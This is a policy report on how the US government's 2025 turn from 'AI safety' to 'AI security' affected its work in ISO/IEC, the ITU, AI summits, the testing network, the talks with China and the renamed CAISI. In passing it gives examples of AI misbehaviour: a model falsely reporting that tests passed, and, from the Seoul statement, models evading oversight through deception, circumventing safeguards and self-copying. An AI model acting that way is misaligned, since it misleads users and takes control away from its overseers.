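# The United States' turn from AI safety to AI security in standards work

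## Who speaks for the United States when AI standards are written?

In 2025 the United States government stopped describing its work on advanced AI as "safety" and began to speak of security, innovation and American leadership. That June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Standards are technical documents that companies and governments agree on, often across borders, and laws and contracts may cite them. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note at the start of their common rulebook. If a standard describes a danger and a way to test for it, companies in many countries may start to check for that danger, while dangers left out of the standard are easier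 to ignore.

It matters whether the new vocabulary changed which dangers Americans raise when they help write AI standards, but this is hard to find out. The president can tell federal agencies which words to use, but has no formal power to tell the American delegation on the main AI standards committee how to vote, because a private institute holds the US seat.

### Safety and security

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, whether the cause is an accident, a malfunction, misuse or the system's own unwanted behaviour. AI security is work to protect AI systems from attackers and the country from hostile use of AI.

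AI safety and AI security overlap a good deal. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is a safety problem because people may die, and a security problem because a hostile person is using the system against the public. But if a model reports that a piece of software passed its tests when the model never ran them, that is only a safety problem, because the user has been misled without anyone attacking the model or using it against someone else.

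Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risks are large-scale dangers to the public from these models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or limits and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without an attacker, so it is mostly a safety issue rather than a security one. An agency could stop working on loss of control, keep all its work on weapons and hacking, and still have a programme that looks complete to anyone who thinks in terms of security. If the change from "safety" to "security" affected the substance of the work, the effect would most likely appear in the work on loss of control.

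### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation on the agency's role in AI standards work, quotes this definition to distinguish standards from what agencies publish on their own. By this definition, a summit declaration is not a standard. Neither is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, though some standards refer to it. Standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

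ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent, non-governmental bodies. Together they run a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittees do the detailed work. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), writes AI standards. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, including attacks on AI systems. Americans who want to promote AI security can therefore work through either subcommittee. The third main venue, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency whose members are governments.

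An ISO/IEC text passes through six stages. The current rules, which took effect on 5 October 2026, replace several sets of procedures with one (ISO, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another body with the right to do so, proposes a project; participating countries vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least five supporters that promise experts (four in a small committee) |
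| Preparation | Experts in a working group write a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft for at least eight weeks | The chair's judgement that the participating countries have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
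| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text, for six weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | The central office corrects and publishes the text | |

"Participating" countries have taken on a duty to vote and contribute in the committee. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can skip the approval stage. A project has 36 months to reach approval, which can be extended once by up to a year. Frontier AI changes faster than that, so a clause about what the strongest models can do today may be out of date before the vote on it.

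Each country has one vote, whatever its size and however many of its companies take part. Suppose that thirty participating countries vote and no one else does. A new project needs twenty votes, so the United States would need nineteen allies to start one. Eight votes against, just over a quarter of the thirty, would stop a draft at the enquiry stage, so the United States would need seven allies to block one. Abstentions do not count. Negative votes without technical comments do not count either, so a government that disliked a draft for its politics would still have to find a technical objection.

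The United States sometimes loses disputes at ISO. In June 2025 ISO approved a subcommittee on express courier services that China's standards administration had proposed and the United States had opposed, according to the Department of Commerce's annual standards report. The United States also objected unsuccessfully to a Chinese proposal for a subcommittee on ports and terminals.

Formal votes come late, though, and working groups have written much of the text by then. Countries appoint experts to these groups, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the countries that appointed them. The ISO/IEC rules also ask whoever proposes a project to make every effort to provide a first working draft. An expert who brings a usable text has an advantage that the voting thresholds don't reflect.

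If a subject is not ready for a standard, a committee can take the easier path of a Technical Report, which needs only a simple majority to start and later to publish. A Technical Report may describe a problem but may not contain requirements or recommendations. Readers who find a frontier risk in an SC 42 publication therefore need to check which kind of document it is before concluding that SC 42 requires or recommends anything about that risk.

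### The American seat in ISO/IEC

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member of ISO, but it relies on US technical advisory groups to work out national positions. Each area of work in which American interests want to take part has its own group, which studies the drafts and decides the US comments and vote. According to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs the advisory group for JTC 1. INCITS's AI committee, INCITS/AI, is the advisory group for SC 42.

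Companies are prominent in INCITS/AI. A membership list from April 2024, in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, names about forty participants, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Intel, as well as John Deere, Visa and two universities. Five are federal bodies: NIST, the National Security Agency, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration. The list also includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, so at least one member that did not answer to the White House might have argued for attention to loss of control. INCITS's *AI*, from the same year, lists officers from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

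NIST likewise says that "government agencies are one set of stakeholders among many". In the 2025 fiscal year, it sent INCITS/AI detailed comments on 18 drafts and project proposals. The Department of Commerce describes these as comments for the US advisory group's "consideration", and they become American comments only if the group adopts them.

On the 2024 list, company employees held the US post in AI, but federal staff have taken such posts in other fields, where they can draft the US positions. In cloud computing, a NIST employee led the US delegation and drafted the US positions for the subcommittee's plenary meetings. In the subcommittee on connected devices, NIST supplied both the chair and the secretary of the US advisory group. After the defeat over courier services, the United States set up an advisory group for the new subcommittee and named the International Trade Administration,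 another Commerce agency, to chair it.

Outsiders can see little of how INCITS/AI reaches its positions. INCITS restricts access to the group's annual report, and SC 42's working documents require a login. NIST has published the number of drafts it commented on and their general subjects. Readers mostly have to infer from the resulting texts what changes NIST requested and which were adopted.

### The chair and the secretariat

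In November 2024 ANSI was the secretariat of SC 42 and the United States held the chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In June 2026 ISO's committee page still listed ANSI as the secretariat and Wael Diab, who has led SC 42 since its foundation, as chair until the end of 2027.

These posts carry procedural power. The chair judges whether members have reached consensus on a draft and decides how to proceed with it after the enquiry vote. The secretariat draws up agendas, prepares drafts for circulation and compiles comments. But the ISO/IEC rules require both to act "in a purely international capacity", and the chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee. The two posts should therefore not be counted as votes for American policy, although the public record does not show how neutral chairs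 remain when they have to judge a close disagreement.

Americans do not lead most of the drafting either. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's list, an American led one of SC 42's five main working groups in November 2024, the one on data. The other four convenors came from Canada, Ireland, Japan and China. The Irish convenor led the group on trustworthiness, whose work includes reliability and the risks of generative AI.

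The chair will soon come open, because nobody may lead the same committee for more than nine years and Diab will have reached that limit by the end of the term. ISO's central office asks a secretariat about its plans twelve months before a chair's term ends, so it will ask ANSI around the turn of 2026 to 2027. ANSI nominates the successor, though the rules now encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. JTC 1 must then approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority. JTC 1's own chair for 2027 to 2029 will be Laura Lindsay, also ANSI's nominee, according to ISO's *2026年にTMB（技術管理評議会）により採択された決議* (2026), a Japanese edition of resolutions by ISO's technical management board. Still, the United States is one of 25 participating countries that JTC 1 listed for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

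### Where the government speaks for itself

At the ITU, the US government is the member, and the State Department leads its delegation. NTIA (2016), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described this arrangement when it joined the delegation to the ITU's standards assembly, which sets the direction of the ITU's standards work every four years. Companies and other outsiders can advise the State Department through its International Telecommunications Advisory Committee, but NTIA explained that the department may accept the advice in full or in part, or reject it. According to a Federal Register notice, preparations for the next assembly were meant to make US positions consistent with US international digital policy. These sources are some years old, but the government's role follows from the ITU's status as a treaty body.

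Unlike at ISO/IEC, member states make the decisions at the ITU. At its plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026, the 179 member states that took part settled the organisation's work programme, including its work on AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They also re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, whom *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) calls Washington's preferred candidate.

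According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a US proposal for the ITU's resolution on AI would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term that US agencies have been under orders to use since 29 September 2026. It would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Whatever became of the proposal, it shows how directly a White House choice of words can pass into a text put before other governments. It also shows a limit to what we can learn about frontier risks from ITU papers. A bar on all governance work would exclude both loss of control and biological weapons, so we can't infer from it which of them Washington takes more seriously.

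CAISI speaks for the United States in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes directly, as a government office, with no ANSI delegation or company committee in between. It inherited the American place in the network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and the United States was the network's first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Each sent experts from its own institute or a similar government-backed office, and the agenda covered synthetic content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems. The network is not a standards body and its agreements are not standards, but a shared test method can be used to develop one.

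In some other bodies, nobody speaks for the United States. *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026) distinguishes bodies with national delegations from those in which people and organisations take part directly. Many technical consortia are of the second kind, and a NIST engineer in one of them has the same standing as an engineer from a Chinese or German company.

### How White House wording reaches a committee

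NIST connects the government with the private standards system. It advises the president on standards policy and chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, where federal agencies coordinate their work. One of the committee's four chartered working groups deals with AI. For AI standards, NIST collects the views of agencies, companies and others, forms its own view and presents it in the standards bodies. It also trained 1,087 federal staff in the 2025 fiscal year and sends a newsletter on international standards to more than 1,500 federal employees. These activities help agencies present the same message, but they give NIST no authority over the companies that participate alongside them in INCITS/AI.

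The president's choice of words therefore matters much more in some bodies than in others. It determines what the State Department proposes at the ITU and what CAISI tells its foreign counterparts, because both follow the administration's instructions. In ISO/IEC, it can influence standards only indirectly, through staff time, drafts, money and persuasion.

Staff time may be NIST's most important means of influencing standards, and it is the least visible. If NIST stops assigning people to a subject, its comments on that subject stop without anyone having to vote against anything. NIST also now prepares Zero Drafts on topics it selects, writing them with public input and then offering them to a standards body as a starting point. Funding works more slowly, through a programme that grew out of extra money from Congress in the 2023 fiscal year. The programme pays for NIST staff proposals on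 standards for critical technologies, which can include research before a standard exists or the creation of a new US advisory group. NIST also uses persuasion. In its presentation, it invites American experts to "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work", and a new administration could well influence which work counts as ill-founded.

The companies may also adjust without being asked. Many of them sell to the federal government, and a firm might quietly drop a subject that the administration dislikes. This is a plausible guess about motives, but a committee's papers would be unlikely to record it.

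This limits what we can conclude from American behaviour in SC 42. If the US delegation kept the same topics after 2025, the government may have changed only its wording, or the new wording may never have reached the people who write the comments. If the topics changed, the companies may have had their own commercial reasons. The American vote reflects what a group of mostly private organisations could agree on. NIST's contributions are better evidence of the government's intentions, because NIST chooses its own subjects and publishes some of what it writes.

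## What did the United States say in Paris, and to other governments since?

American officials who deal with other governments answer to the president, so their speeches and signatures should show the new language most clearly. They first used it before a large international audience in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Since then the administration has refused one summit declaration and endorsed another, stayed in a network of government AI testers, argued against a larger role for the United Nations and proposed an AI warning system to China. For most of that time, its officials talked to other governments much more about who should govern AI than about what could go wrong with it.

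### Vance's speech

The AI Action Summit drew participants from more than 100 countries to Paris on 10 and 11 February. It was the third in a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, in England, as the "AI Safety Summit". In *Remarks*, Vice-President JD Vance (2025) told the audience he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and free of ideological bias, to see that it created jobs, and to avoid excessive regulation. He also asked for international rules that would help people build AI.

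Later in the speech, Vance gives his reasons for distrusting safety rules. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he compares AI with the steam engine and argues that over-regulation would deter the people who must take risks to develop it. He then invites governments to consider whether the safety rules that large companies ask for would serve the public or the companies. That is a fair question to put to a dominant company, but the answer does not settle whether a danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Vance does not go through the dangers that earlier summits had named, so he gives no argument that any of them is small.

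In his sharpest line, he said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He softened it near the end. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as denying "that all concerns about safety go out the window", though he still thought governments should concentrate on the opportunity.

Most of the dangers Vance described came from hostile governments. He warned that authoritarian states used AI for surveillance, censorship, propaganda and military intelligence, and sometimes stole the technology. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten the public. These are AI security concerns. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, and said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but are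 tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits hostile use of AI but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act without a person using it.

### Two refusals

The United States declined to sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI. The list of signatories published with the statement has 58 countries, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories agreed to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. They also called for "a global reflection" on AI governance that would cover safety, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. They reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific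 panel on AI.

The signatories used the word "safety" freely and praised the earlier summits for their work on it. Yet they named few specific dangers. They mentioned inequality, market concentration and risks to "information integrity", but not cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

According to the Law Gazette, the United States declined to give its reasons for not signing. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had questioned the wording of the declaration, which was said to refer to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Together with Vance's speech, those reports suggest that the administration disliked the declaration's social aims and its support for international governance, but this is an inference and should carry less weight than a stated reason.

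The United Kingdom did state its reasons. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Downing Street denied that the American position had influenced its decision not to sign the declaration. Later that week, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

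The two governments may therefore have wanted different changes to the document. Britain complained that it said too little about danger and was not clear enough about governance. The American objection, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, was that it included too much about governance and social goals.

### The risks named at Bletchley and Seoul

Under President Biden, the United States had supported much more specific language. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it among 28 countries, including China, that took part with the European Union. The participants traced the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that don't do what people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned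 disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries, this time without China, and a representative of the European Union went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to people outside governments who wanted chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The United States endorsed this fairly detailed account of loss of control. The statement does not list cyberattacks as a separate severe risk.

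The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contains none.

Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul statement, 21 signed the Paris declaration, which dropped the risks they had named nine months before. This suggests that the United States was not to blame for the omission. An American signature would not have put those risks back. American diplomats may have argued over the draft before the summit, but the reported dispute concerned other wording. The refusal to sign in Paris is therefore good evidence of what the administration thought about international governance, but almost no evidence of what it thought about biological weapons or loss of control.

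### New Delhi, a year later

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the other delegations. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" held back competition, protected established companies and kept developing countries out of the AI economy.

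Kratsios conceded that people needed reasons to trust AI, and he listed protections for children, free speech, intellectual property and workers. He also mentioned the danger of backdoors in AI infrastructure, and warned that centralised control in the name of safety could make AI a tool of tyranny. He did not mention any frontier risks in the speech.

In the same speech, he announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as making a purchase or changing a file. CAISI's acting director described the plan at a panel with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the initiative was to support voluntary standards on agents' security, how they prove their identity and what they have permission to do. The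 director gave the example of a hospital that avoids AI agents because it cannot tell how they handle patients' personal information. Limits on an agent's permissions could help contain a system that misbehaves on its own, but the summary of the session presents them as a way to win customers' trust.

This time the United States endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. They were among nearly ninety countries and organisations on the list published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of industry-led voluntary measures. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt, but named no particular frontier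 risk.

| Summit text | Did the United States support it? | Hostile use and other misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Misuse, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | "Issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yes | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Evasion of human oversight, including deception and self-replication |
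| Paris, February 2025 | No | Only risks to "information integrity" | Not named |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Only security in general | Not named |

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, alongside continued opposition to binding rules and new governing bodies. This is plausible but incomplete, because the Paris declaration was not binding either. The Paris signatories backed the UN's projects, wanted coordination in international governance, and referred to gender equality and the UN's development goals, all of which the New Delhi declaration omits. General language about sharing AI's benefits was evidently acceptable to the United States, since it appears throughout the New Delhi declaration.

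Any of these differences could explain why the United States refused one declaration and endorsed the other. Kratsios attacked UN governance and "obsessions, such as climate or equity" in the same speech, so his remarks do not show which difference mattered. The administration may also have wanted good relations with India, where it was offering American AI to companies and the government. More important here, neither declaration names a major frontier risk, so the American endorsement did not restore anything that had disappeared after Seoul.

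### The network of testing institutes

The administration could have left the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States had founded under Biden. The network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, where the United States and other governments affirmed the need for coordination in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). At the network's first meeting, in November 2024, members and other organisations committed more than $11 million to research. ANSI reported that the American contribution was $3.8 million through USAID, the foreign aid agency, for work in partner countries that included research on the risks of synthetic content.

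By February 2026 the network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It had the same ten members, and the United States was active in it. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and invited companies and technical organisations. On 13 February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated evaluations, in which software gives a model tasks and scores its answers. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the agreement reflected much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. American staff had brought a text and other governments had adopted ideas from it, which is also how members influence a standards committee.

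NIST's announcement does not contain the word "safety". It credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. NIST also describes American aims in openly political terms, saying that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. The other members presumably have national interests too, but this language is a reason not to treat technical cooperation as neutral or unaffected by the change of policy.

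At its founding, the network's agenda included risk assessments for advanced systems. The 2026 announcement shows that members still compare ways of measuring what AI can do, but it does not identify the risks or dangerous abilities they want to measure. It therefore cannot show whether American priorities changed. A good method for running a benchmark works for questions about virology, hacking or school mathematics, so the method reveals little about which risks worry the people who wrote it.

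### Governance by international bodies

The administration has been much less willing to cooperate at the UN and its agencies. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the two projects that the Paris signatories had supported, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He complained that such forums dwell on risk and serve as an excuse for central control, but he did not dispute any particular finding or proposed safeguard.

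The American proposal to keep the ITU out of AI governance also failed. The United States remained involved in the agency, however, and in November 2026 it backed the re-election of the American secretary-general. The administration evidently wanted influence in the ITU but a narrower role for the agency in AI.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, distinguished more explicitly between governance and cooperation in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* quotes him calling the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But officials were discussing the possible benefits of coordinating with other countries against cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Helberg called these "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", and added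 that the administration had not yet decided what to do about them.

A short answer at a public event shouldn't be read as a complete list of American concerns, but the examples fit the security vocabulary closely. Cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure can be frontier risks when powerful models help the attackers. Biological weapons, which would fit just as well, and loss of control are both missing. The phrase "real-world harms" also echoes Kratsios's contempt for "speculative risks" four months earlier. If officials consider loss of control speculative, the phrase would exclude it without naming it, though neither man explicitly made that distinction.

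In the quoted remarks, Helberg objected to governance by supranational bodies, although Nextgov's headline said the United States opposed "global AI standards". The administration opposed global governance in New Delhi but also used the occasion to promote voluntary standards for agents. Kratsios did contrast the American approach with "imposing global standards", but he seems to have objected mainly to imposing them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise supported work among like-minded nations while attacking international efforts that it said had promoted burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence.

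The record mostly supports the distinction between governance and technical work. American officials stayed in the testing network, offered help with standards and endorsed a declaration made up largely of voluntary projects, but they criticised the UN dialogue and tried to narrow the ITU's role. Some technical work, however, depends on governance decisions. A country that wants to test for dangerous capabilities has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and what level is unacceptable, as the ministers in Seoul recognised when they planned their thresholds. Since January 2025 the United States has worked with the network on how to run tests, but in its published statements about that work it has not said where the thresholds should be.

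A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the administration wants to keep the final say. Other governments can outvote the United States at the UN and the ITU. In the testing network, members work towards consensus, and a summit declaration has American support only if the United States signs it. ISO/IEC fits this explanation less well, because the United States can lose votes there too, but companies have a large part in that work and no government has to adopt the result. If this explanation is right, American resistance to an international body is weak evidence of which risks American experts would include in a voluntary standard.

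### The talks with China

In September 2026 the administration began to discuss serious AI incidents with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare for a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should move from "opaque to more transparency". Trump was still resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

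China's public response was cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea and that the proposal did not address American controls on chip exports. The two presidents then ended their meeting without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

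EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that, in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent presented the warning channel as part of a broader dialogue that Trump had ordered. The two governments would also discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them. Bessent called the subject "superintelligence", but by then that was the administration's term for AI in general, so the talks may not be limited to systems far beyond human ability.

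Human oversight is the item on this agenda closest to loss of control. In Seoul, ministers treated a model's ability to evade oversight as a severe risk, but the American speeches in Paris and New Delhi did not mention it. If Bessent meant that kind of oversight, the United States had returned to the subject in a conversation about national security, with the country that its new language was partly meant to help it beat. However, the wording comes from a news summary, and "human oversight" can also mean something narrower, such as keeping a person in charge of military decisions.

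In mid-November, shortly before talks were due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described a plan for each government to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could in principle cover a model that escapes its operators' control as readily as a cyberattack carried out with one, depending on what the two governments decide to count as an incident.

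## What did renaming the AI Safety Institute change?

The AI Safety Institute was the US government office responsible for studying the dangers of AI. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. The list is better evidence of the government's priorities than the name, because civil servants can go on studying a danger that officials no longer mention. CAISI kept most of the work on weapons and hacking but lost the general commitment to safety, and it gained duties that concern trade and foreign competitors.

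### The agenda in 2024

NIST set up the institute at the direction of President Biden, who had issued an executive order on AI in 2023. In May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for it. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, work out and spread good safety practices, and support institutions and coordination around AI safety. It hoped to remedy the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and improve immature testing methods.

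None of these goals names a particular danger. Staff could study accidents, misuse or loss of control under any of them.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They would also work with its staff on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. Together with its British counterpart, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation," said Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director.

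Three months later, the institute became chair of a new federal task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects as radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list ends with "and more" but does not name loss of control.

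TRAINS makes it harder to say that security simply replaced safety in 2025, because the Biden administration was already running a detailed security programme within a broad safety programme. NIST presented the task force as a way to maintain American leadership and keep adversaries from misusing American innovation, language Vance could have used in Paris less than three months later. The administration announced nothing as detailed on loss of control, so that subject depended more on the general word "safety" to cover it. The task force continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

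### New terms for the research consortium

The word "safety" began to disappear before the institute was renamed. In 2023 NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory.

In early March 2025, a month after Vance's speech, NIST sent the members a revised agreement. According to Wired's reporting, as summarised in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported instead that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to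 the three terms from their objectives. That would be a more drastic change, because members can still study a subject that has been dropped from a list of skills.

The phrase "ideological bias" came from an executive order that Trump signed in January. "Responsible AI" and "AI fairness" are mostly associated with discrimination and other social effects, and "AI safety" seems to have been removed with them as part of the same unwelcome vocabulary. If so, NIST dropped the term that covered frontier risks because of a dispute about ideological bias. None of the reported changes deals specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. That raised the question of how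 Republican priorities might affect the way NIST studies powerful systems.

### Lutnick's six functions

For a time it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Fortune (2025) reported fears in February that layoffs would gut it. But the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senators at a confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world".

On 3 June Lutnick kept the office and renamed it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was an odd charge to bring against an office that developed tests and guidelines, and Lutnick then gave its successor a mandate consisting largely of national security work. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government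 for testing and research on commercial AI, with six functions:

1. Write guidelines on AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
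4. Look for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors.
5. Coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office, the intelligence agencies and others.
6. Represent American interests abroad, guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

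FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the office's main role was "more or less the same". This is fair for model testing, but there are some real differences from 2024.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance US innovation while keeping AI secure | Safety dropped, innovation added |
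| Agreements with developers | Access to models; research on capabilities and safety risks | Voluntary agreements; evaluations of risks to national security | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Among the subjects of TRAINS | The three examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Advice on improving models | Safety improvements | Security guidelines and best practices | Kept for security, dropped for safety in general |
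| Work with other agencies | Chair of TRAINS | Coordination with a similar set of agencies | Kept |
| Work with other governments | Coordination around AI safety | Defence of US interests against foreign regulation | Cooperation dropped, trade role added |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate goal | Assessment of capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International standards | Better metrics and testing methods | US "dominance" | Aim of dominance added |

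Some work missing from the 2025 list continued. For example, CAISI stayed in the international testing network, although the six functions don't include cooperating with other governments' institutes.

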